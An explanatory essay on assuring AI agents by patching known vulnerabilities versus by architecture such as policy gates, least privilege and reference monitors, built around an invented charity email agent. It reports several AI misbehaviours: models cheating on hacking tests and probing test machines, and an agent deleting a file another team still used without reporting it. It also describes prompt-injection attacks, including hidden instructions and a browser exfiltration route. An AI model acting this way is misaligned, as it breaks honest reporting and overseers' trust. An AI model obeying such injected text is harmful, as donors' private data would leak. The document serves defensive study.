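# Functional safety versus structural safety: should assurance rest on lists of known vulnerabilities or on system architecture?

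## What is the difference between functional and structural safety?

Functional safety and structural safety are two grounds for trusting a system not to cause harm. The functional ground is that testers, users and attackers have looked for weaknesses, and the developers have fixed every one they learned of. The structural ground is that engineers have separated and connected the system's parts so that a failure in one part cannot reach the parts that could do damage. Most systems rely on both. The choice between them is more pressing for AI models, because nobody can fully specify how a large language model will behave, and there is no obvious point at which to stop searching for its weaknesses.

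"Functional safety" and "structural safety" are not a standard pair of terms. Engineering standards use "functional safety" for something else, and "structural safety" has several unrelated meanings. Calling the functional approach *closing known vulnerabilities* and the structural approach *architectural assurance* avoids most of the confusion. A known vulnerability is a specific weakness that someone has found and described, so that developers can list it, test for it and fix it. Assurance means justified confidence that a system has a stated property, and also the work of producing that confidence.

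### The office agent

In this invented example, a small charity uses an AI agent to handle its correspondence. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions. *The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain et al., 2026) describes such systems as calling tools on their own, keeping a lasting memory and carrying out multi-step plans. The charity's agent has tools to read incoming email, query the donor database and send messages. The database holds names, home addresses, gifts and bank details. When a donor writes to ask for a receipt, the agent reads the email, looks up the gift and sends a reply. The harm to prevent is a leak of donor records to an outsider.

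In an AI agent, the model produces only text. Ordinary software, called the agent framework, passes information to the model and carries out the actions specified in that text. *Containment Verification* (2026) is a paper on proving properties of such frameworks, whose behaviour people can specify and check because they are conventional programs. The paper contrasts this with methods that work on the model, which depend on learned behaviour that nobody can verify.

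Records could leak by accident if the model confused two donors with the same surname. They could also leak through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in data the model reads, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. *AI Safety & Security*, an online primer, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a document containing an instruction to email the user's files to an attacker. The software gives the model the request and the document as one run of text, so the model can't reliably tell which words came from whom. In June 2025, EchoLeak became the first known attack of this kind on a production system that needed no click from the victim. It took a single crafted email, and anyone can email the charity.

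### Two ways to stop the leak

A team that works by closing known vulnerabilities would start by attacking the agent. Testers might email it an order to forward the donor list, hiding the order in white text on a white background or putting it in an attachment, or they might pose as the charity's auditor. Whenever an attack succeeded, the developers might add a filter for hidden text, train the agent further, or make its standing instructions firmer, and then they would rerun every attack. At the end, the charity would have a list of attacks, each with a fix and a passed test. The list would be evidence about how the agent handles those attacks, but the team would not have tested it on emails unlike any of them.

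A team using architectural assurance would start by drawing every path from the donor database to the outside world. This design has only one, in which the database returns a record and the model reads it, then requests that the framework send a message. The team could put a policy gate on that path, which is deterministic code that checks each of the model's requests against fixed rules before allowing or refusing the action. The charity's gate might limit each task to one donor's record and, once the agent has opened that record, allow plain-text messages only to the address stored in it or to staff. If a hostile email took over the model completely and made it request the donor list and a message to a stranger, the gate would refuse both. The team does not have to guess the attacker's wording, because the gate does not read the incoming email. *Containment Verification* places this idea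 in an older engineering tradition of fail-safes, whose guarantees hold even when the system they control malfunctions.

The rule blocks some legitimate work. A donor who writes from a new address gets no answer until a staff member steps in, and the agent cannot compile a mailing list. The guarantee also depends on a trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for it to hold. These are the gate's code, the database's access controls and the list of staff addresses. The drawing of the system must also be complete. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes a similar agent with tools for email, database queries and web browsing, and a filter that checks outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent queries the database, encodes the result in a web address and passes it to the browser, which the filter does not check. Adding a browser to the charity's agent would open the same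 path, and a gate on the message tool would not block it. McCann also cautions that a system that enforces its policy perfectly will enforce a bad policy just as perfectly, which applies to every design of this type. If someone enters a stranger's address in the staff list, the gate will let records go there every time.

Developers of commercial agents document the search for vulnerabilities more often than separation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that 18 had bug bounties or programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 9 had documented sandboxing or a virtual machine, which confine a program to a closed-off part of a computer. These figures count what developers disclose, so some of the other 21 agents may well run in sandboxes too. The index also lists known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of the 30. The documented incidents were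 concentrated in agents that operate a web browser and related to prompt injection.

There is some direct evidence that a system's design affects safety independently of the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a study by Yin and colleagues, who tested agents that act in physical surroundings on 750 tasks and found that the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. "Architecture" there means everything about how an agent is built around a model, so the result supports attention to design in general but provides little evidence about gates in particular. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* makes the same general point for buyers of AI systems, that two systems of similar capability can attract different attacks and need different safeguards, depending on how their builders put them together and what they connect to.

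### What engineers mean by functional safety

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical and electronic equipment, published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. This standard and related ones give "functional safety" a fixed meaning. IEC (2004), a basic guide, defines it as the part of a system's safety that comes from equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs". In the guide's example of an electric motor that might overheat, a sensor in the windings that cuts the power in time is functional safety, but insulation that withstands the heat is not, even though it may protect against the same danger. Another example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, a circuit must cut the motor and apply a brake, and the blade must stop within one second.

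None of this concerns lists of weaknesses, and the same safeguard can be functional in one sense and structural in the other. The charity's policy gate has to operate correctly each time the model makes a request, so an engineer trained on IEC 61508 would compare it to the sensor in the motor and might call it functional safety. In the contrast with closing known vulnerabilities, the gate counts as structural. A design in which the component that reads email has no password for the database would be closer to the insulation.

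The functional-safety standards require architectural measures. The IEC guide calls functional safety only one method of dealing with hazards and says that other means, "such as inherent safety through design, are of primary importance". It lists common-cause failures, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once, among the sources of danger that the standard aims to minimise. Where one system performs several protective functions without enough independence between them, the whole system must meet the requirements of the most demanding function. IEC is preparing a third edition of the part on system design, which adds requirements on common-cause failures; voting on it closed on 13 November 2026. The guide, which predates language-model agents, also says that the complexity of programmable electronics makes it impossible in practice to determine every way of failing or to test all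 possible behaviour. An engineer who certifies the brake on the blade will therefore use both test results and arguments from design. The contrast is between these two kinds of evidence, which are produced within the same profession and often by the same person.

Writers on AI use these terms in different ways. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems with bodies, uses the engineers' meaning of functional safety and gives mechanical interlocks as an example. Hossain and colleagues audited three widely used agent frameworks for "structural safety guarantees" at the level of architecture, which is the sense that matters for the office agent. McCann uses "structural safety" in a similar way but contrasts it with "statistical safety". In research on refusals, "structural" can refer to the form of a request. *Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups* reports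 that five models differed widely in how well they recognised and refused a harmful request after someone split it across several files and sub-agents. In civil engineering, "structural safety" refers to whether a building or bridge will stand up under its loads.

### Accidents and attackers

A failure is an event in which a component stops doing what it should. A hazard is broader. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses the definition by Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, of a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions its surroundings can supply. For the charity, the hazard is that one component can read a stranger's email, read donor records and send mail to anyone. No loss occurs until a stranger is hostile or the model makes a mistake. The charity cannot control the strangers, but it can change the system so that no single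 component can do all three. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in design, implementation, data handling or operating environment that an adversary can exploit.

Safety and security are usually distinguished by whether there is an adversary. Lin and colleagues assign unintended harm to safety and deliberate attack to security, and illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Alice can guard against random noise on the line by adding a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes. But an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, say that safety work protects the surroundings from the system, while security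 work protects the system from malicious outsiders. They also point out that a path to failure that accidents trigger one time in a million may fail every time once an attacker controls it. A long record of trouble-free operation is therefore much better evidence about accidents than about attacks.

Prompt injection is a security breach, but the harm that follows may be a safety matter. IEC's definition of safety covers only injury and damage to health, whether direct or through damage to property or the environment, so a leak of donor records would seldom qualify. Discussions of AI use the word more widely. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) requires analysts to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions when they look for hazards, but leaves the security measures to other standards. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), an article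 on the Chinese use of one word for both safety and security, gives an example of why the two need separate names and a joint analysis. A carmaker argues that its self-driving system has a safeguard for every hazard the company has identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and changes how the car perceives the road, and this security breach defeats the safety argument. The charity's gate has a practical advantage here, because the same rule stops both a mix-up between two donors and a deliberate theft.

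In many industries, developers set out such an argument in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The standard is acceptable safety because all systems carry some risk, and engineers consider a system safe when its risk falls below a level that society tolerates (National Academies, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, 2025). Both the list of closed vulnerabilities and the drawing of paths can serve as evidence in a safety case.

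### Coupling

The idea that design can itself be a source of accidents owes much to the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who published *Normal Accidents* in 1984 after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow classified systems by their interactive complexity and their coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in sequences that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot follow as they happen. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with no time to pause and few substitutes when something breaks. Perrow considered a university complex but loosely coupled, a dam tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a nuclear plant both complex and tightly coupled. He called accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled "normal", meaning that they may be rare but are to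 be expected from the way the system works. Extra safeguards may fail to prevent them because each one adds complexity.

The office agent has both properties on a small scale. A stranger's email and a query to the donor database are unrelated on the charity's organisation chart, but the model processes both together as text. The agent can also go from reading to sending in seconds. If the framework held outgoing messages for an hour for someone to review, the coupling would be looser in Perrow's sense.

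Software engineers use "coupling" more broadly, for any path by which the state or failure of one component can affect another. Besides data, these paths include passwords, memory, networks, shared hardware, and even shared training, since two copies of a model may make the same mistake. A coupling boundary, such as the policy gate, is a point in the design where engineers remove, narrow or check such a path so that a failure on one side does not spread to the other. *From bits to atoms* reports that risks in robots rarely stay in the layer where they start. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) warns that failures can emerge from interactions between agents, including agents from different organisations.

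Leveson went further, arguing that safety is a property of the whole system. It emerges from how the parts interact, so nobody can establish it by checking them one at a time. She also holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and the office agent illustrates both points. Suppose the email tool delivers the email, the model follows the instructions in it, the database returns what the model asked for and the message tool sends it. Every tool has worked as its makers intended, but the donor list has leaked. With the gate in place, the list would not leak even if the model misread half the emails it received. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies methods from this tradition to a coding agent inside an AI company, on the same premise that hazards arise from interactions as well as from broken components.

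Dobbe describes a fatal 2016 crash that shows the same pattern outside software. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. US investigators found that the car's control system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path, and that the design let the driver stop paying attention for long stretches. Better-made parts in the same design would not have saved the driver. Leveson's definition of a system also includes the people who operate it and the institutions around them, so architectural assurance has to cover them too. The charity's system therefore includes the volunteer who keeps the list of staff addresses and anyone who later decides to give the agent a web browser.

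## What does closing every known vulnerability establish?

The charity's testers attack the agent, fix the weaknesses that let attacks succeed and rerun every attack. Software companies developed this routine long before anyone built AI agents. Someone discovers a weakness, it is given a number on a public list, the affected organisations decide how urgent it is, developers repair it and testers check the repair. This provides good evidence that, on a given date, attacks using the listed weaknesses no longer worked against a given version of the system. Most people who rely on such a list want to conclude that the system is unlikely to fail, but that also depends on how many weaknesses nobody has found yet and on whether the repairs hold.

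### From discovery to retest

Researchers find weaknesses by reading the code or running a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something crashes. Companies also pay outsiders to report weaknesses, and victims of an attack find them by working out how the intruder got in. Testers find many of the weaknesses in AI agents by red-teaming, which means playing the attacker, as the charity's team did with its hidden instructions.

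For ordinary software, the main public list is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which the American non-profit MITRE has run since 1999. Each entry gives one flaw an identifier and names the affected product, so that a company, its suppliers and its auditors know they are discussing the same flaw. The list grew by more than 40,000 entries in 2025. Organisations cannot deal with that many at once, so they rank them, often by a severity score from 0 to 10 that reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage that would cause.

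Attackers may never exploit a severe flaw, however. In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. A flaw enters the catalogue only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. The catalogue held around 1,500 entries at the end of 2025, and US federal agencies must fix the listed flaws by set dates.

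Each entry in the lists for AI is a type of weakness, whereas a CVE entry is a single flaw in a single product. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, with prompt injection first, and has published a similar list for agents since December 2025. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue collects the techniques that attackers and researchers have used against AI systems. EchoLeak, the attack that needed only one crafted email, received a CVE number, and Microsoft closed that flaw in its Copilot assistant, but nobody can close prompt injection as a whole in the same way. If the charity works through the OWASP list, it will not have closed ten vulnerabilities, but it can show that its testers tried some attacks of every type, which is a useful check on the breadth of their work.

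Repairing a flaw may mean installing a supplier's update, changing the agent framework's code or retraining the model. To retest the system properly, the testers then repeat the attack that exposed the flaw and run the system on ordinary work to see whether the repair has broken anything.

### The case for fixing what is known

Attackers reuse methods that work. In March 2017 the maintainers of Apache Struts, a package for building websites, published a fix for a serious flaw. The American credit bureau Equifax failed to install it on one of its sites. Attackers exploited the flaw in May and took personal data on about 147 million people. If the charity's donor database ran on software with a similar flaw, an attacker could reach the database directly, and the policy gate on the agent's messages would not stop them.

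Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches found that attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 20% of cases. Organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws the study tracked in internet-facing equipment, and the median fix took 32 days. In some of the 20%, only the attacker knew about the flaw, so prompt patching would not have helped. It would have prevented many of the others, at little cost compared with redesigning a system.

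The routine is also easy to check. An auditor who doubts an entry on the charity's list can send the email it describes and watch what the agent does. The auditor would have to understand a whole design to check that it has only one path from the database to the outside world.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the charity's team puts 10,000 test emails through the agent and no donor record leaks. Let *p* be the unknown fraction of emails on which the agent would leak. If the tests are independent of one another, the probability that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual convention, a statistician rules out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

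(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call it the rule of three.

With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.0003, or 300 leaks per million emails. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show that. An agent that handles 100 emails a day receives 36,500 a year, and at the bound it would leak about 11 times a year. The team would need three million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million.

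The calculation also overstates the evidence for the agent's safety, because it assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of 50 attacks provide closer to 50 tests' worth of evidence than 10,000. Test emails that the team wrote in March cannot include a trick that someone invents in June. The bound does not cover an attacker, who will repeat whatever wording works. Once the developers repair a failure by changing the model or its instructions, the earlier 10,000 tests are evidence about the previous version. Applying those results to the new version may be reasonable after a small change to the gate's code, but is much harder to justify after retraining.

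Aviation authorities want a catastrophic failure of a flight-critical system to be no more likely than about one in a billion per hour of flight. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish such a rate. By the rule of three, establishing it with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years. Even 10,000 copies running side by side would need about 34 years. Butler and Finelli also found that models that extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as developers fix bugs would need impractically long testing too.

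Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An observer who starts with no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for a certain time without failing can give only about even odds that it will run for the same time again without failing. Much greater confidence must come from another source, such as knowledge of the design, and they doubted that such knowledge could make up a gap of several orders of magnitude.

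The charity does not need the one-in-a-billion failure rate required of an aircraft, and a computer can run millions of simulated emails through the office agent. The number of tests needed is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in 1993. But it is as hard as ever to know whether the simulated emails resemble the ones strangers will send.

### Do the flaws run out?

If a system contained only a few dozen flaws and acquired no new ones, patient fixing would eventually make it safe. An article in the national-security publication Lawfare treats whether flaws are sparse or dense as the most basic unknown in the field. Finding and fixing them is worth the money if they are sparse, but if there are several thousand, removing one makes no meaningful difference.

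Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities makes software more secure in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). He examined how often people reported vulnerabilities in several widely used programs and found no clear evidence that the rate fell as the programs aged. If so many flaws remain that fixing the reported ones barely reduces the total, an attacker denied one flaw can use another. Publishing a flaw may then do net harm, because attackers can read the announcement before many users install the fix.

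In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested whether fixing flaws leaves fewer to find in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. They traced each vulnerability reported over seven and a half years to the version that introduced it. They found strong statistical evidence that reports of the oldest flaws were becoming rarer, so fewer of those flaws remained. The decline was slow, as flaws present in the first version they studied had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Those flaws made up 62% of the total, and the rest came from later code changes. OpenBSD is a favourable case because most software changes faster and gets less scrutiny.

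Both studies measured how often people found flaws, which depends on the searchers as well as the software. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, borrows security researcher Halvar Flake's comparison of the search to fishing in a murky lake, where a dwindling catch may mean that the lake is empty or that the fisherman needs a net.

In 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing used AI to find many flaws in important software, but developers had patched almost none of them by early June, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). According to the post, Anthropic released too little detail for outsiders to judge the data. Justin Cappos, who helped to develop the format of a US government contest for AI security tools, said in NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that the tools did better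 than expected on complex flaws but that many AI-generated reports were junk. SRLabs, a security consultancy, considers the number of reports a poor measure of progress if the fixes never reach a released version. The discoveries do show that years without reported flaws had not meant the software was free of them. They do not settle whether the number of flaws is finite in practice. To find out, someone would have to hold the code constant, keep improving the search and see whether new discoveries become rarer.

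### Who writes the patches?

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that progress in software security used to depend on how fast people could find vulnerabilities, and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. An obvious remedy is to have AI write the patches too. Researchers disagree about how well it can do this, largely because they define a repair differently.

A patch can pass a test without fixing the flaw. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. In one situation, mruby's compiler, which translates programs into simpler instructions, miscounts a list of arguments and fails to pack them into an array. The component that runs the instructions expects an array and reads memory it should not. The developers corrected the count, while an AI agent added a check where the crash occurred. The check stopped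 the reported crash, but the compiler still produced wrong instructions. A similar operation still caused the same illegal read, and some programs could now give wrong answers without warning.

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, chosen so that the right place for the fix was not where the program crashed. The top three agents stopped the supplied attack in more than 97% of tasks. Their scores fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers tried other attacks on the same flaw, and to roughly half when the program also had to keep working correctly. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved. On an older set of public flaws, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched those published by human developers, which suggests that the models had memorised some of them. High scores on old flaws may therefore be weak evidence of how well agents can fix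 new ones.

The password-manager company 1Password reported a lower figure for six recently disclosed flaws, each of which needed changes in several places. For *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), its researchers had ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches and excluded 400 in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix. Of the rest, 26.0% removed the flaw and left the program's behaviour otherwise intact. Another 20.1% removed the flaw but changed something unrelated, for instance by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. The models succeeded 31% of the time when the prompt contained carefully checked advice and 15% of the time when it contained deliberately wrong advice.

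The security firm Trail of Bits called this benchmark misleading. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* summarises the firm's objections that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and that the models worked only at their default level of reasoning. The firm's review also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the attack the researchers supplied. Trail of Bits says this figure overstates repair, because blocking one attack does not fix a flaw. In both this benchmark and PatchBench, the rate falls between blocking a known attack and repairing the flaw behind it, from 86% to 26.0% here and from 97% to "roughly half" in PatchBench.

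Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, also criticizes the 1Password study for arithmetic errors and neglect of earlier research. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post, objects that the study has no human baseline, and that the first human fix was also defective in the only two cases that can be checked from the paper. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the objection is fair because the practical alternative to an AI patch is one a human writes in a hurry. 1Password has since acknowledged that its constraints may have limited what the tools could do. PatchBench is the better guide because it covers many more flaws and agents, though it also selected difficult flaws.

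The figures will probably rise. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that the best configurations in early 2026 correctly patched about 45 of 63 flaws, compared with 33 for a 2025 baseline on the same set. OpenAI has also released stronger models since the one 1Password tested.

In the disputed study, more than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation itself in place. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, user input could reach a component that would run it as code. Both models often responded by filtering out certain characters. The sound repair was a small architectural change: replacing the component with a restricted one that could not run arbitrary code. Some design changes go further and remove a whole class of flaws.

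Patching also carries a risk, because every patch changes a working system. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, say the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. They add that organisations are rushing to patch flaws that AI tools have uncovered, and that this haste can cause glitches. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. The evidence that patching caused the other outages is weaker. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade, and that the US government saw no sign that the outages were linked.

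### Flaws that no tool can recognise

Better models may write better patches, but Saxe gives reasons to expect that some bugs will remain however skilled the models become. Some bugs are visible in the code itself, such as a program that writes past the end of its memory, and cheap AI can find and fix most of these. Others break a rule that exists only in people's heads. In Saxe's example, a hospital database should show patient records only to doctors who are US citizens, but it also shows them to nurse practitioners. No model, however intelligent, can find that error from the code alone. Sometimes people have not yet decided what the rule is. The charity, for example, may never have decided whether a volunteer should see a donor's bank details.

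Saxe makes a related point about mathematical proofs of correctness. A proof might show that a program can do no harm as long as the data it receives is safe. If someone has broken into the trusted website from which the program downloads its data, the proof is still valid but its assumption is false.

Many attacks also need no bug. Saxe imagines a self-spreading AI program that talks people into giving up their passwords and card details, then uses these to rent more computing power and copy itself. At the charity, a caller with a plausible story might persuade the volunteer to add an address to the staff list. Saxe still argues for fixing as many bugs as possible, starting where a dollar prevents the most harm, because each fix makes an attack more expensive.

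### Why a model is harder to patch than code

A developer can find the lines of code that cause a bug in the charity's policy gate, explain what is wrong with them, change them and trace which other functions depend on them. A language model's behaviour comes instead from billions of numerical weights, and retraining usually adjusts many of them at once. Retraining the agent on examples of hidden instructions therefore also changes how it handles everything else, by an amount developers cannot calculate. They can show that the model now passes the tests, but they cannot identify the cause of the original failure and show that it is gone.

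The side effects of training can appear in behavior the training did not target. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or deceptive answers about 20% of the time to a selection of questions unrelated to code.

Developers can give the model firmer instructions instead of retraining it, but these also have unpredictable effects. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how often 22 models cheated on a series of hacking exercises, for example by looking up the published solution. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under these instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the machines that ran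 the test. A team whose list of known vulnerabilities included only web searches would have recorded a success and missed the shift.

### Testing by list of scenarios

Because developers cannot inspect a model for faults as they would inspect code, much of the public evidence about model safety comes from running models through fixed sets of scenarios. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, covers 17 such sets. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring but defeats the purpose of the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The reward hacking set has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each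 variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

This is a sound way to compare models, because all of them face the same scenarios and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. A charity choosing a model for its agent would have good reason to prefer the first of these two. The results are much weaker evidence about how often the agent would misbehave in the charity's office. Repeated runs show how consistently a model behaves in one scenario, but they do not add new situations. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the 25 scenarios, so they are not a random sample of the situations an agent might meet. Even if they were, a model that never cheated in any of them could, by the rule of three, still cheat in about 12% of other situations.

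Defences that pass a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt. Gray Swan therefore also runs public contests in which people devise their own attacks. In an earlier contest on prompt injection, summarised on Gray Swan's *Latest News* page, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. In the contest of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Against the most resistant model, 0.3% succeeded. Even at that rate, if each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

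## How does a boundary between components stop a failure from spreading?

A coupling boundary limits how far an attacker who has taken over the model can get towards the donor records and the outside world, but it does not prevent the takeover.

*Safety*, a textbook chapter on software that includes machine learning, explains the idea with Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas when the pressure rises can prevent the explosion even if the walls are thin. The chapter recommends treating machine-learning models as unreliable components and designing the rest of the system to handle their mistakes.

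Engineers who design aircraft electronics call the area inside such a boundary a fault containment region. Harper, Alger and Lala (1991), in *A design approach for ultrareliable real-time systems*, define it as a region whose components keep working correctly whatever fault occurs outside, and whose own faults cannot make outside hardware fail. A faulty region can still send out wrong data, however. In guidance for NASA, Hodson, Loveless and colleagues (2024), in *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems*, draw the region around components that share hardware, and they note that engineers do not usually count a data connection as sharing. Two flight computers can therefore be in separate regions even though one can send the other a false altitude. At the charity, data is the main danger, because a hostile email damages no hardware.

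### Removing or narrowing a path

The simplest way to stop a failure from spreading between components is to leave them unconnected. Older airliners had a separate computer for each main function, with little communication between them, so a fault in one had few ways to reach the others. Removing a connection blocks every failure that would have spread through it, including failures nobody has thought of. The drawbacks are duplicated equipment and lost functions. If the charity takes the database password away from its agent, no email can make the agent leak a record, but the agent can no longer write receipts.

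Sometimes information only needs to flow one way. A data diode is a network link with a light transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. No light can travel back, so an intruder on the receiving side cannot send commands to the sender. Some nuclear plants use diodes to pass readings from their control systems to office computers. The link can still carry harmful data to the receiver, and the sender gets no acknowledgement, so it often sends everything more than once. The charity could build something similar in software. The agent would write receipt requests to a queue, and a small program with access to the database would read the queue and email a standard receipt to the donor's stored address. No donor data would return to the agent. A hostile email could still trigger unwanted receipts, and the agent could not adapt its replies to what a donor had given.

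Where data has to flow both ways, engineers can narrow the connection. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so the principles were meant to make flaws fewer and less serious. One of them, least privilege, gives every program and user only the access the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. The charity's agent needs names, addresses and gifts to write receipts, but not bank details. If its database account cannot read bank details, an attacker who takes over the model cannot get them through that account, though the data the agent can read remains exposed. Someone also has to work out what access each task requires and update the permissions as the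 work changes.

Separation of privilege, another of the eight, requires two keys held by different people, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. The charity could require two employees to approve each new address on the staff list. A caller with a plausible story would then have to deceive both employees, but adding an address would take longer.

### Checking every request

A narrow connection still needs a check on what passes through it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, maintenance and crash recovery, when designers are tempted to make exceptions. They also advised scepticism about reusing the result of an earlier check to save time. If a volunteer leaves the charity and the policy gate still uses yesterday's staff list, the agent can keep sending her donor records.

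Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, had already described a component for this job, the reference monitor. It compares each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. The report set three requirements for any implementation:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements.
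- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson used these requirements to explain why GCOS III, a mainframe operating system of the time, was insecure. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. The check therefore did not cover every access. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the reference monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely. Several teams had also broken into it, but Anderson thought that if they had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown. The charity's clean test record is inconclusive for the same reason.

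Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, reports that the check can take single-digit microseconds, which is negligible beside the time a language model takes to answer. The design is harder, because developers have to route every action through the gate and keep the gate small as people ask for exceptions. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become standard practice but that simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Tallam also warns that a series of actions can cause a leak even if the rules permit each one. The charity's gate therefore tracks which record the agent has opened and uses that to decide where a message may go.

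The gate also needs a rule for requests that nobody anticipated. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, it refuses everything that the rules do not explicitly allow. Saltzer and Schroeder favored this default because people notice the mistakes it produces. If the charity forgets to add a new employee to its list of permitted recipients, she will soon complain that her messages are missing. If the charity instead kept a list of forbidden recipients and left out an attacker's address, the records would go out and probably nobody would notice. Refusing by default also blocks some legitimate work, and staff who are blocked too often may ask for looser rules.

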